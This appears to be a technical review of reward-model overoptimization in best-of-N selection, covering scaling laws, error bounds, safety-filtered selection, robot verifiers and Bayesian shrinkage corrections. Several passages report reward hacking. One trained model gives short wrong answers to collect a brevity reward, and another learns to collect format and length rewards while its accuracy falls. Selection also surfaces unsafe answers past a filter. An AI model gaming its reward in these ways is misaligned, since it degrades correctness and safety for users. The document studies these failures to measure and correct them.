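For best-of-N, the average gold score followed a simple formula:

R = d(α − βd).

R is the winner's gold score minus the reference model's average, in standard deviations of the gold score. d is the square root of the KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues calculated as log N − (N − 1)/N. α is the slope of R at d = 0, and β sets how quickly the slope declines. R peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β, the peak's location, as the peak score.) R returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

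With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak has a height of 1.00 and occurs at d = 2, or about 147 candidates. The last column of the table shows the result if the proxy score were the gold score plus equal normal noise, with just enough noise to match the formula at N = 10.

| N | d | Gold score, d(α − βd) | Gold score, equal normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
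| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 2.31 |

The top of the curve is very flat. Going from 100 to 1,000 candidates reduces the gain by less than 5%, and eliminating it would take about 24 million candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000 and then tested it at N = 60,000, where its prediction held up.

If proxy scores are roughly normal, the winner's score is about √2·d standard deviations above average, so d measures how extreme the winning score is. If the noise is also normal and equally large for every sample, a fixed share of that score is real, and the gold score rises almost in a straight line with d. More noise makes the line flatter but never makes it slope downward. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the difference between the proxy score's slope and α to ordinary noise.

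The term −βd² requires errors that grow faster than the score. This can result from heavy tails, noise that is larger on poor answers, or a bias towards some feature that becomes common among the top scores. A developer cannot tell from the curve alone which of these is responsible.

### Larger reward models and more data

β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, roughly with the logarithm of their parameter count. Small changes in β have large effects. In the worked example, halving β doubles the peak score and moves the peak from 147 candidates to about 24 million.

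The size of the reference model mattered less. When Gao and colleagues replaced a reference model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, selection improved the answers less, because the larger model's answers were already better before selection. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores barely changed.

Proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Quadrupling the amount of data raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same data four times did not change it. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

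Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled part of this gap with newer models: a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the gold model, and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with up to N = 8,192 candidates. The highest gold score that each proxy reached at any N grew linearly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation and a formula with log M explained 99.0%, but for the two larger proxies √(log M) fit significantly better.

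A simplified model explains why the growth is so slow. It assumes that answers have independent normal rewards and that comparisons give no information about answers outside the training data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so even a perfect chooser can do no better than the best of those 2M, and the expected maximum of n normal draws grows like √(2 log n). Real reward models generalise to new answers, so the good fit is somewhat surprising. In practice, going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons gives a slightly larger gain than going from 6,000 to 60,000.

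The trend held even when about a third of the comparison labels were reversed. It describes the height of the peak, not the decline after it. If a proxy's gold score was still rising at 8,192 candidates, the score there would count as its peak.

### When more candidates must eventually hurt

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) asked how far true quality can fall with a given reward model. They measured the reward model's quality by ε, its root-mean-square error over the reference model's ordinary answers. Selecting from N samples makes any answer at most N times as likely, so the reward model's mean squared error on the selected answer is at most Nε², and its average error is at most √N·ε.

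This gives a bound on the winner's shortfall compared with a good policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most

C/N + √N·ε.

C measures how rarely the reference model produces good answers. If one answer in 50 is good and the comparison policy always returns a good one, C is 50. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows, because a larger batch is also more likely to contain an answer that the reward model overrates. With ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 at N = 100 and 1 at N = 10,000, where the guarantee is useless.

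Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the loss grows like √N·ε. In these cases, the large errors fall on answers that the reference model rarely gives. A small average error therefore cannot rule out a large loss, but a particular reward model may do much better than the worst case.

In this analysis, the best N scales as ε^(−2/3), so cutting the reward model's error tenfold raises the best N by a factor of only about 4.6. The bound on the shortfall also shrinks by a factor of about 4.6, whereas a more cautious selection rule from the same paper would shrink it tenfold. Sriraman and Block defend best-of-N when performance is measured by win rate, but their bound still includes a reward-hacking term that grows with N.

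### What decides the shape of the curve

An imperfect reward model need not lower the quality of the selected answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if the error is the same for every answer, their ranking doesn't change.

Gui and colleagues give a general rule. Rank all of the reference model's answers to a prompt by reward score, and let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at percentile u, with u running from 0 to 1. The winner's average true reward is then

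V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du.

As N grows, the weight N·u^(N−1) shifts towards the top percentiles, and at N = 64 about half of it lies above the 99th. True reward can therefore fall as N grows only if Q decreases somewhere, and a decrease very near the top has no visible effect until N is large.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four possible patterns as N grows: true reward rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls throughout. Their claim that no other pattern is possible for any bounded, non-negative true reward is too strong. For example, if true reward is 0 for the bottom half of scores, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.99th, and 1 above that, the winner's average true reward rises to 0.93 at N = 6, falls to 0.06 at N = 500 and rises above 0.99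 at N = 100,000. Gui and colleagues prove the weaker statement that V(N) has no more turning points than Q, so the four patterns cover every case in which Q turns at most once.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy exactly right except among the highest-scoring answers, where higher scores went with lower true reward. Even when this affected only the top 5% of answers, ordinary best-of-N did noticeably worse than a tuned, softened version from about N = 50 onwards, and the softened version's reward was 10% higher. At N = 50, 92% of batches contain at least one answer from the top 5%.

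They also repeated the gold-model design with small models. The reference model had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies had 44 million each, and the gold model was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. As the number of candidates grew to as many as 12,600 for each of 800 prompts, the gold score rose and then fell for some of the proxies.

### Falls in the share of correct answers

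Tasks with checkable answers don't need a gold model. Huang and colleagues tested four reward models on such tasks, with 8,192 candidates per question from the language model Phi-3-Mini. The table shows how much, in per cent, selection changed accuracy compared with the reference model's ordinary answers. MMLU here means the mathematics and chemistry parts of a multiple-choice exam, and MATH is a set of mathematics problems harder than those in GSM8K.

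| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

With OASST on GSM8K, accuracy first rose and then dropped below its starting point. The loss on MMLU is less certain because its margin of error is almost as large as the loss. The other three reward models still helped on every task at N = 8,192, although it is unclear from these figures whether fewer candidates would have helped more. LLAMA-RM beat the larger ARMO-RM on two of the three tasks, so a larger reward model is not always better.

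*From Curiosity to Caution* reports larger falls for OASST with a different language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and at most 512 candidates. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5%. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell with two newer but small reward models from the Skywork family, which have about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters.

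One high-scoring wrong answer in that study was a long step-by-step solution that halved the wrong quantity and did not give the final answer in the required format. Some of the measured fall may come from formatting, if the reward model gives higher scores to long explanations that leave out the line a checking program looks for. A correct answer in the wrong format would be a much smaller problem for a user than an incorrect answer.

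### Reward models that show no fall

Gui and colleagues found far fewer failures. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500, and scored the answers with four reward models. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, accuracy showed no statistically supported fall as the number of candidate answers grew in any of the eight combinations of reward model and dataset. With Skywork Qwen3-4B, accuracy on MATH-500 was still rising at 256 candidates.

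The only clear failure occurred when the question was removed from the input. Accuracy with the reward model Tulu-3 8B then peaked at N = 4 and fell by 6.0 percentage points by N = 256. When the question was only masked and the usual conversation format was kept, the fall was too small to distinguish from chance. The unusual input format may therefore have caused much of the failure, so a developer could cause overoptimization by giving a reward model answers in a format it was not trained on.

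They then analyzed public data with 32 answers per prompt, covering 13 reward models on five tasks. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, answers in the top eighth of scores were at least as good as average. All six exceptions were on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems where tests decide whether the code is correct. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and then fell by 5.9 points. Three other models lowered accuracy from the start. By N = 32, it had dropped by 16.5 points with Starling-7B, 17.1 with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B, despite its size.

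Gui and colleagues found that ordinary ranking accuracy was useful for identifying cases where drawing fewer answers would help on held-out data. When a case that would benefit was compared with one that would not, the first had lower ranking accuracy 97% of the time. Their own measure, based on the top eighth of scores, distinguished the two correctly 98% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. In theory, ranking accuracy can miss a flaw in the extreme tail, but it missed little in these data.

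Finding no fall up to N = 32 or 256 is limited evidence that scores will not fall with more samples. In the worked example of the scaling law, the gold score at N = 256 is less than 1% below its peak, so an experiment that stopped there would detect no loss. But LLAMA-RM's large gains at N = 8,192 show that a good reward model can remain worth using far beyond that range. For a developer who draws a few hundred answers to mathematics problems, a weak reward model is a more immediate concern than an inevitable decline.

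None of these experiments measured harm. The checking programs record only whether an answer is correct, and the gold models combine everything into one score. A reward model could therefore pass all these tests and still favour the most dangerous answers that a safety filter lets through.

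## Experiments that select on reward and safety together

Few experiments have selected outputs on both a helpfulness score and a safety score, and most of them date from 2026. In a large experiment on language models, Wachi and colleagues took harmful requests from three public test sets (JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench), removed duplicates, and used 714 for the test and 179 for calibration. The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each request. Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta, filtered out answers to which it assigned less than a 95% probability of being safe. A Beaver reward model then ranked the remaining answers.

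A third model, the HarmBench classifier, stood in for the true safety criterion. A failure is a returned answer that Llama Guard accepted and the HarmBench classifier labelled unsafe. To get results for smaller batches, Wachi and colleagues averaged over 100 random orderings of each prompt's answers. Their failure rates exclude batches in which the filter accepted no answers.

The failure rate rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. Picking at random among the accepted answers gave a lower rate, and the gap widened as N grew. The ranking therefore added failures beyond those caused by the filter's mistakes alone.

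### Two ways to return an unsafe answer

Filter-then-rank selection returns an unsafe answer if the filter accepts only unsafe answers, or if an unsafe answer outscores every safe one. Wachi and colleagues counted the two cases separately. They also repeated the selection with a Skywork reward model, keeping the answers, the filter's decisions and the safety labels fixed.

| Cause of failure | N = 1 | N = 256, Beaver | N = 256, Skywork |
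|---|---|---|---|
| Only unsafe answers passed | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe answer outscored the safe ones | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total (parts may not add up, due to rounding) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

At N = 1, an answer has no competitors, so every failure is of the first kind. With 256 answers, the filter nearly always accepts at least one safe answer if it accepts any, which removes 7.5 points of failure. But competition between safe and unsafe answers adds 11.7 points with Beaver, more than the larger batch removed, and 5.3 points with Skywork. On identical sets of accepted answers, Beaver ranked an unsafe answer first more than twice as often as Skywork.

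The reward score distributions show the same reversal. Among accepted answers, unsafe ones were more likely than safe ones to reach very high Beaver scores, while safe ones were more likely to reach very high Skywork scores. Skywork's advantage may not hold with more samples, because 256 answers per prompt provide little evidence about rarer answers.

The experiment cannot show whether Beaver overrates the unsafe answers or whether those answers really are more helpful to someone making a harmful request. Beaver was trained on helpfulness rankings that set harm aside, so it might correctly score a complete set of dangerous instructions above a refusal. Skywork was trained on different preference data. If the people or models that labeled those data rated harmful answers lower, Skywork's scores would already contain some of the information that the filter missed. Wachi and colleagues did not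 test this explanation.

GPT-5-mini graded the returned answers, and the average grade fell as N grew while the Beaver score rose. But the rubric gives zero to any unsafe answer, however useful it would be to the person asking, so an increase in unsafe answers would lower the average grade even if Beaver's scores had measured helpfulness perfectly. Separating reward error from true helpfulness would require a helpfulness grade that ignores harm.

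### A second filter

Wachi and colleagues also replaced Llama Guard with ShieldGemma, a smaller safety classifier from Google, and chose its threshold on the calibration prompts so that it accepted about the same share of answers (82.4%, against 83.0% for Llama Guard). With Beaver ranking, the failure rate rose from 12.1% to 14.8% between the two values of N. The standard errors are 1.0 and 1.3 points, so this rise is weak evidence by itself, but both values of N used the same prompts, which makes the comparison more precise than those errors suggest.

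The published percentages imply the following counts at N = 256:

| What the filter accepted | Prompts | Unsafe answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0 |
| Only unsafe answers | 7 | 7 |
| Safe and unsafe answers | 277 | 97 |
| Only safe answers | 421 | 0 |

Of the 104 failures, 97 came from the 277 prompts whose batches contained both safe and unsafe answers. The reward model ranked an unsafe answer first on 35% of these prompts. A developer could have avoided all 97 failures by choosing a different answer from the same batch.

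Excluding prompts for which the filter rejected every answer also hides part of the effect. ShieldGemma rejected 14.2% of single answers, but with 256 answers per prompt, it rejected all of them for only 1.3% of prompts. If these abstentions count as safe, the share of all requests that led to an unsafe answer rose from roughly 10% to 14.6%. Drawing more answers makes abstention rarer, and abstaining is often the right outcome for harmful requests.

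These figures apply to one answer-writing model and to prompts chosen to elicit harm. They also depend on the HarmBench classifier, which makes mistakes. If some answers that Beaver scores highly are safe but the classifier labels them unsafe, the measured rise is too large.

### Robot actions scored by a faulty simulator

Experiments with simulated robots avoid the labelling problem because an accurate simulator can show whether an action was really safe. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The tasks came from the LIBERO-Safety benchmark. In one example, the robot must put an apple on a plate without touching nearby obstacles or a simulated human hand.

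At each decision, the model proposes N short sequences of movements. A verifier simulates each one and gives it a task score between −1 and 1 and a safety score between −1 and 0, where 0 means no predicted violation. The robot picks the sequence with the highest average of the two scores, which is weighted selection with λ = 1. It carries out that sequence for five control steps, then decides again.

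Khattar and colleagues put three kinds of fault into the verifier and left the simulator that executed the actions unchanged. One fault added random errors, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, to each coordinate of the predicted object positions. The other two made the verifier's simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. Both scores come from the same faulty prediction, so one error can make both too favorable. If the verifier places a cup 10 cm from its real position, a movement that misses the cup and hits the hand may appear to reach the cup and avoid the hand.

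They ran ten attempts at each of 60 cases (20 tasks at three levels of difficulty). The first row below shows the robot acting without selection, and the others show selection among 75 candidates. The last two columns show the average scores that the verifier and the accurate simulator gave the selected actions.

| Verifier | Safe completion | Attempts with a violation | Predicted score | Accurate score |
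|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (N = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% | – | – |
| Perfect | 49.8% | 4.5% | – | – |
| Position errors | 44.5% | 9.8% | 0.190 | 0.020 |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% | 0.0328 | 0.0268 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% | 0.0310 | 0.0256 |

The accurate score of the selected actions was about a tenth of the predicted score with position errors, and about four fifths with the other two faults.

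Even so, a faulty verifier did not make the robot more dangerous overall. Pooled over the three faults, violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1%, which could be chance, and safe completion rose from 43.8% to 47.0%. The faulty verifiers produced about half of the perfect verifier's gain in safe completion but only a fifth of its reduction in violations.

### Missed and accepted violations

An unsafe action can be selected even when the verifier has predicted the violation, because a high task score can outweigh the safety penalty. Khattar and colleagues call this an accepted unsafe choice. In a missed unsafe choice, the verifier predicted no violation but the action caused one. A heavier safety weight can prevent many accepted unsafe choices but not missed ones, because a missed action already has a perfect safety score.

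To isolate the missed choices, they applied filter-then-rank selection, which they call safety-first selection, to records from the 40 easier cases with position errors. The filter rejected every candidate with a predicted violation. All 75 candidates were available at each decision, so they could compare what the rule would have chosen from the first 5 with what it would have chosen from all 75. Missed unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

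Some of this rise may come from decisions that the count for the smaller batch left out. With 5 candidates, the verifier predicted a violation for every candidate at 268 decisions, and the count excludes these because the rule selects nothing. With 75 candidates there were no such decisions. If a quarter of those 268 decisions led to an unsafe choice that the verifier missed once more candidates were available, they would account for the whole increase. That would still be a drawback of searching further, since the robot would act where it had previously found no action that looked safe. But the robot would not be replacing a safe action among the first 5 with an unsafe one. The published counts do not separate these two cases, and Khattar and colleagues did not test whether stopping at those decisions would have been safe.

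The 161 missed choices are probably only a little over 1% of all decisions, since there were 400 attempts with at most 40 decisions each. But a robot makes many decisions per task, and one collision is enough to spoil an attempt. The number of attempts with two or more missed choices also rose with N for all three faults.

Khattar and colleagues counted missed choices under weighted selection for the two faults in the arm's response, using separate runs at each N. As N increased, the count rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. Safety-first selection would have made the same choices at those decisions, because any action with a perfect safety score that weighted selection picks must already have the highest task score among the actions predicted to be safe.

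Missed violations can increase while total violations fall slightly because, with more candidates, there is more often an action that the verifier predicts to be both safe and useful. Selection can then avoid the violations the verifier predicts, and those it fails to predict make up a growing share of the rest. This explanation fits the data but does not follow from them, because the pooled result counts attempts in all 60 cases, while the missed choices are individual decisions in 40 of them. A perfect verifier misses no violations, so the violations in 4.5% of its attempts must be ones it predicted, including any from decisions where every candidate was unsafe.

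### Tasks where more search did harm

Performance got worse on some tasks, which the average does not show. On the easiest obstacle-avoidance tasks with position errors, going from 30 to 75 candidates raised the average predicted score from 0.182 to 0.202, but the accurate score fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217. Safe completions fell from 16 to 10 out of 50, and attempts with violations rose from 7 to 9. Correlated errors would produce this pattern, in which the selected actions look better on the combined score but are less useful and less safe. However, the change in violations is far too small to be conclusive.

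Failures on other tasks affected only one measure. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, a banana-placing task reached its goal in every attempt, but attempts with violations rose from 4 in 10 to 8 in 10 as N increased from 5 to 50. In a soda-can handover task, position errors cut safe completions from 5 in 10 to 1 in 10 at N = 75, with no violations.

Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, so they show which failures are possible but not how common they are. On the hardest human-safety tasks with an arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% between N = 30 and N = 75 with ten attempts per case. The decline persisted when they tested 18 attempts per case, with safe completion falling from 77% to 64% and violations rising from 13% to 20%. But the predicted score also fell over this range, so the decline cannot be explained simply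 by selection of samples with increasingly high but wrong scores.

### Fitting the weights to accurate scores

A developer could give less weight to the less reliable score. Khattar and colleagues tried this with a method from *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) that fits the weights of several scores so that the selected candidates do well on a trusted reward. They used accurate scores of saved candidates to fit a separate pair of weights for each fault, and compared these with equal weights. Both versions used a softened selection rule with 75 candidates.

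| Fault | Safe completion, equal → fitted | Violations, equal → fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Position errors | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |

For position errors, the fitted weight of the safety score was exactly zero, although safety counted for half of the trusted reward. The predicted violations were evidently too unreliable to improve the selected actions on that reward. Ignoring them raised safe completion slightly but also increased violations.

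For the other two faults, the weights came from only three cases, which may explain why they helped in one condition and hurt in the other. Even with more data, the method could not distinguish a missed violation from a safe action, because a fixed pair of weights treats every perfect safety score alike.

### A cost budget met on paper

Chittepu and colleagues tested weighted selection on ordinary language-model answers, drawing 20 per prompt from Llama-3.2-3B. Their calibrated λ of 0.605 lowered the selected answers' average cost score from −3.50 to −4.13, which met the budget of −4. They measured these scores with the same learned cost model they had used to calibrate λ.

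They then scored answers to 1,024 test prompts with models that had not been used for selection. Judged by the Beaver reward and cost models, answers selected without a penalty were very harmful, and the calibrated λ greatly improved the balance between helpfulness and harm. Raising λ to 2 reduced helpfulness and gained little safety. But GPT-4o-mini's ratings of both helpfulness and harmlessness were almost the same at all three values of λ.

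Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini is the less suitable judge, because its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings are strongly correlated and the Beaver scores are not. If a judge bases both ratings on general quality, a gain on one and a loss on the other can cancel out. On this reading, the penalty worked even though GPT-4o-mini's ratings did not show it.

This explanation doesn't fully account for their other results. They tested methods that use the scores to steer the model word by word as it writes. GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings for those methods did improve as λ rose, so the judge could detect a change in safety. The steering methods may have changed the answers more than choosing among 20 finished ones did.

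A less favourable reading is that the Beaver models share errors with the models used for selection. The selection models were trained on BeaverTails, a dataset from the group that developed the Beaver models. If all these models miss the same kind of harm, selection could lower both learned costs without making the answers safer. Evaluation by GPT-4o-mini, which has a different origin, would then show little change.

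The answers may also have become slightly safer, but the ten-point scale was too coarse to show it. To tell which explanation is right, people could label the answers selected with λ = 0 and λ = 0.605 for harm alone, without knowing which value was used to select each answer.

An earlier study by Chittepu and colleagues, on high-confidence safety constraints, had the same difficulty. They trained language models on a reward and a cost, then plotted every test answer by its scores from their own reward and cost models. An unhelpful, harmful answer that both models misjudged would appear on the plot as helpful and harmless.

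### Combined rewards in training

Research on combining several rewards began with training rather than selection. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) described their study as the first on overoptimization of combined reward models. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches a reference reply, and the other reward measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They used an average of other automatic measures of text quality as a proxy for true quality.

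When training used either reward alone, true quality rose and then fell. The reward level at the peak was called the proxy point. A surface fitted to predict true quality from both rewards together peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate proxy points. Training that aimed for the joint peak gave better results than training that aimed for the separate ones. How far a developer can safely push one reward thus depends on the level of the other.

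Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to correlation between the rewards. But their experiment used only one pair of rewards and did not vary the correlation, so it shows an interaction without establishing its cause. Neither reward measured harm. The surface also relied on runs that each optimized only one of the rewards, and none reached the predicted joint peak.

More recent work shows that a combined reward can fail even when each of its parts is accurate. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with one point for a correct answer and one for an answer under 200 tokens. When asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, a model trained on the sum of the two rewards replied only "1", although the correct answer is 4.

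Suppose a long attempt is right 90% of the time and a very short one is never right. The long attempt earns 0.9 points on average, while the short one earns a full point for brevity, so training moves the model towards short guesses. Qwen3-4B solved 22.0% of problems within four tries after training on the sum of the two rewards, and 58.1% when Li and colleagues awarded the brevity point only to correct answers. Reducing the weight on brevity delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

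*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for mathematics training with fixed weights. The total reward rose while accuracy fell, because the model had learned to collect the rewards for format and length.

Best-of-N is less exposed to this failure because it scores finished answers. With the two rewards of Li and colleagues, a correct long answer and a wrong short one each score one point, and an answer that is both correct and short scores two. But the result means that a rising combined score with falling quality in the other experiments does not prove that the models' errors are correlated, or even that there are errors. In the robot study, for example, unsafe choices were accepted because the weighting allowed violations that the verifier had predicted.

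### Which studies measured the errors

None of these studies reports the correlation between reward errors and cost errors. Khattar and colleagues came closest, because for position errors they scored every saved candidate in both the faulty and the accurate simulator. Their records therefore contain each candidate's task error and safety error, from which they report the gap in the combined score and the number of missed violations. The correlation could be calculated from the same records, but it would describe faults the researchers designed rather than the errors of learned models.

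Wachi and colleagues measured how often selection failed and how reward scores differed between safe and unsafe accepted answers. These are the measurements needed to predict failures of filter-then-rank selection, but they do not show how much of a high score was error. Chittepu and colleagues published correlations between ratings, not errors. Moskovitz and colleagues observed only a shift in the best reward levels. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* compares individual cost scores with expert judgement and gives examples of safe answers that the Safe RLHF cost model scored as unsafe, but it does not pair these errors with reward errors.

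A direct measurement would also need carefully chosen trusted labels. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that one common way of auditing automatic judges gives a biased estimate of how their errors vary together. Its correction uses two reference measurements and works only if their errors meet certain independence conditions.

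## Shrinking the scores before choosing

Smith and Winkler published a correction along with their theorem. The decision maker replaces each estimate with a posterior mean, the option's expected true value given all the estimates, and then picks the option with the highest posterior mean. This requires a prior distribution, which describes how true values vary before anyone has estimated them, and a model of how estimates scatter around the true values. In the normal model, the correction shrinks each estimate towards the prior average, and shrinks noisier estimates more.

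### Why the disappointment disappears

Let V be the full set of estimates, and let μ̂_i = E[μ_i | V] be the posterior mean of option i's true value μ_i. V determines the winner w, so the expected true value of w given V is μ̂_w. The forecast is also μ̂_w, so the expected disappointment is zero for every V and therefore zero on average.

Choosing the option w with the highest posterior mean also does at least as well on average as any other rule using the same estimates. If another rule picks option j, the expected true value of that option is μ̂_j, which cannot exceed μ̂_w. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives this second argument, which Smith and Winkler did not make explicitly. Both proofs assume that the prior and the noise model are right.

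Picking the option with the highest posterior mean adds no bias, because a posterior mean is right on average over all cases with the same estimates, and the chooser sees those estimates. An unbiased raw estimate is instead right on average over repeated analyses of an option with a given true value, which the chooser doesn't see. In the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about the correction, one reader objected that adjusting the estimates only produces a new batch with the same problem. That objection would apply if the adjusted estimates were unbiased in the same sense as the raw ones, but they are posterior means.

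Sometimes the estimate needs a further adjustment for how the data were selected. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) uses the example of students whose true ability has mean 0 and variance 1, and whose test scores equal that ability plus an error of variance 1. A student who scores 2 has an expected ability of 1, even if we look only at students with high scores. But if every student can retake the test until the score is high enough, weak students reach high scores too, so a score of 2 is weaker evidence of ability.

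*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for online experiments at Meta. Posterior means need no further adjustment if a company tests many different product changes and launches the successful ones, but they do need it if the company tests one change repeatedly and counts only the successful tests. Best-of-N resembles the first case because each candidate has its own true reward. A developer who scored one answer several times with a randomised judge and kept the highest score would be in the second case.

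### Estimating the prior from the scores

For one reward score in the normal model, the posterior mean is

m + k(r̂ − m), with k = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_e²),

where m is the average true reward of the reference model's answers to the prompt. A developer rarely knows m in advance, since some prompts get better answers than others. Smith and Winkler's hierarchical version treats m as uncertain too. If m varies between prompts with mean m₀ and standard deviation σ₀, its best estimate is a weighted average of m₀ and the average score in the batch. The weight on the batch average is

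Nσ₀² / (Nσ₀² + σ_r² + σ_e²).

When all three standard deviations are 1, this weight is 0.83 for 10 answers and 0.98 for 100, so the prior average for a large batch comes almost entirely from the batch itself. *The optimizer's curse* notes that Rogard, Gelman and Lu also used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis in their paper on multilevel decision trees.

If the developer knows how noisy the scores are, the batch also provides an estimate of k. Another comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example. Nine boxes hold gold coins, and the label on each shows the number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Should you take the box marked 60, or a tenth box whose label of 50 is exact?

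The nine labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice account for 66.5 of that variance, leaving about 5 for real differences between the boxes, so k is about 5/71.5, or 0.07. The estimate for the box marked 60 is then 49.4 coins, so the box marked 50 is the better choice. All nine noisy boxes actually held 45 coins. Nine labels give only a rough estimate of k, but here it was good enough to change the choice from the box marked 60 to the box marked 50.

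Shrinking scores towards the batch average does not remove an error that all the answers share. If the cost model underestimates the cost of every answer to a prompt by 0.5, the batch average is also 0.5 too low, so the error remains after shrinking.

### Tweedie's formula

The normal formula can be badly wrong when true values are not normal. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, examines a more general correction that Herbert Robbins first reported in 1956. Suppose a score z equals the true value μ plus normal noise with variance σ². Whatever the distribution of true values,

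E[μ | z] = z + σ² · (d/dz) log p(z),

where p is the density of the scores. The derivation is short. The density p(z) averages the normal density of the noise, centred on μ, over all true values. Differentiating that normal density with respect to z multiplies it by (μ − z)/σ². The slope of log p at z is therefore the average of (μ − z)/σ² given z, and rearranging gives the formula.

The prior no longer appears, so someone who knows σ² and has enough scores to estimate p can find the posterior mean without knowing how true values are distributed. Geneticists use this to correct the apparent effects of gene variants. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse in genetic association studies* describes how they estimate log p by dividing the range of observed effects into equal intervals.

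In an invented example, one answer in ten has a true reward of 3, the rest have 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

| Score | Correct posterior mean | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 2.73 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 1.96 |

The normal formula uses the right mean and variance but shrinks every score by the same proportion. Tweedie's formula gives the correct column because it uses the actual density of the scores, which flattens out near 3 instead of falling more and more steeply as a normal density would.

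The formula is hard to apply to best-of-N because the winner has the highest score in its batch, and the slope of log p is hardest to estimate where scores are scarce. Pooling scores from many prompts gives more data, but this helps only if scores on other prompts are a good guide to this one. Efron discusses relevance as a general issue for methods that learn a prior from the data. The formula also needs the noise variance, which cannot be estimated from scores alone without an assumption about the shape of the distribution of true values.

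### Shrinking two scores together

With a reward score and a cost score, the normal formula becomes a matrix equation. Let T be the covariance matrix of true reward and true cost, E the covariance matrix of the two errors, and z the pair of scores measured from their averages. If the errors are independent of the true values, the posterior means are

T(T + E)⁻¹ z.

The scores have covariance matrix S = T + E, which a developer can estimate without labels. The same equation then becomes z − ES⁻¹z, so the developer needs only S and E. This is Tweedie's formula for two normal scores, with E in place of σ².

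In the hard case, where true reward and true cost have a correlation of +0.8 and their errors have a correlation of −0.8,

T = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1], E = [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1], T + E = [2, 0; 0, 2],

with semicolons separating the rows. T(T + E)⁻¹ is then half of T, so

- expected true reward = 0.5r̂ + 0.4ĉ
- expected true cost = 0.4r̂ + 0.5ĉ.

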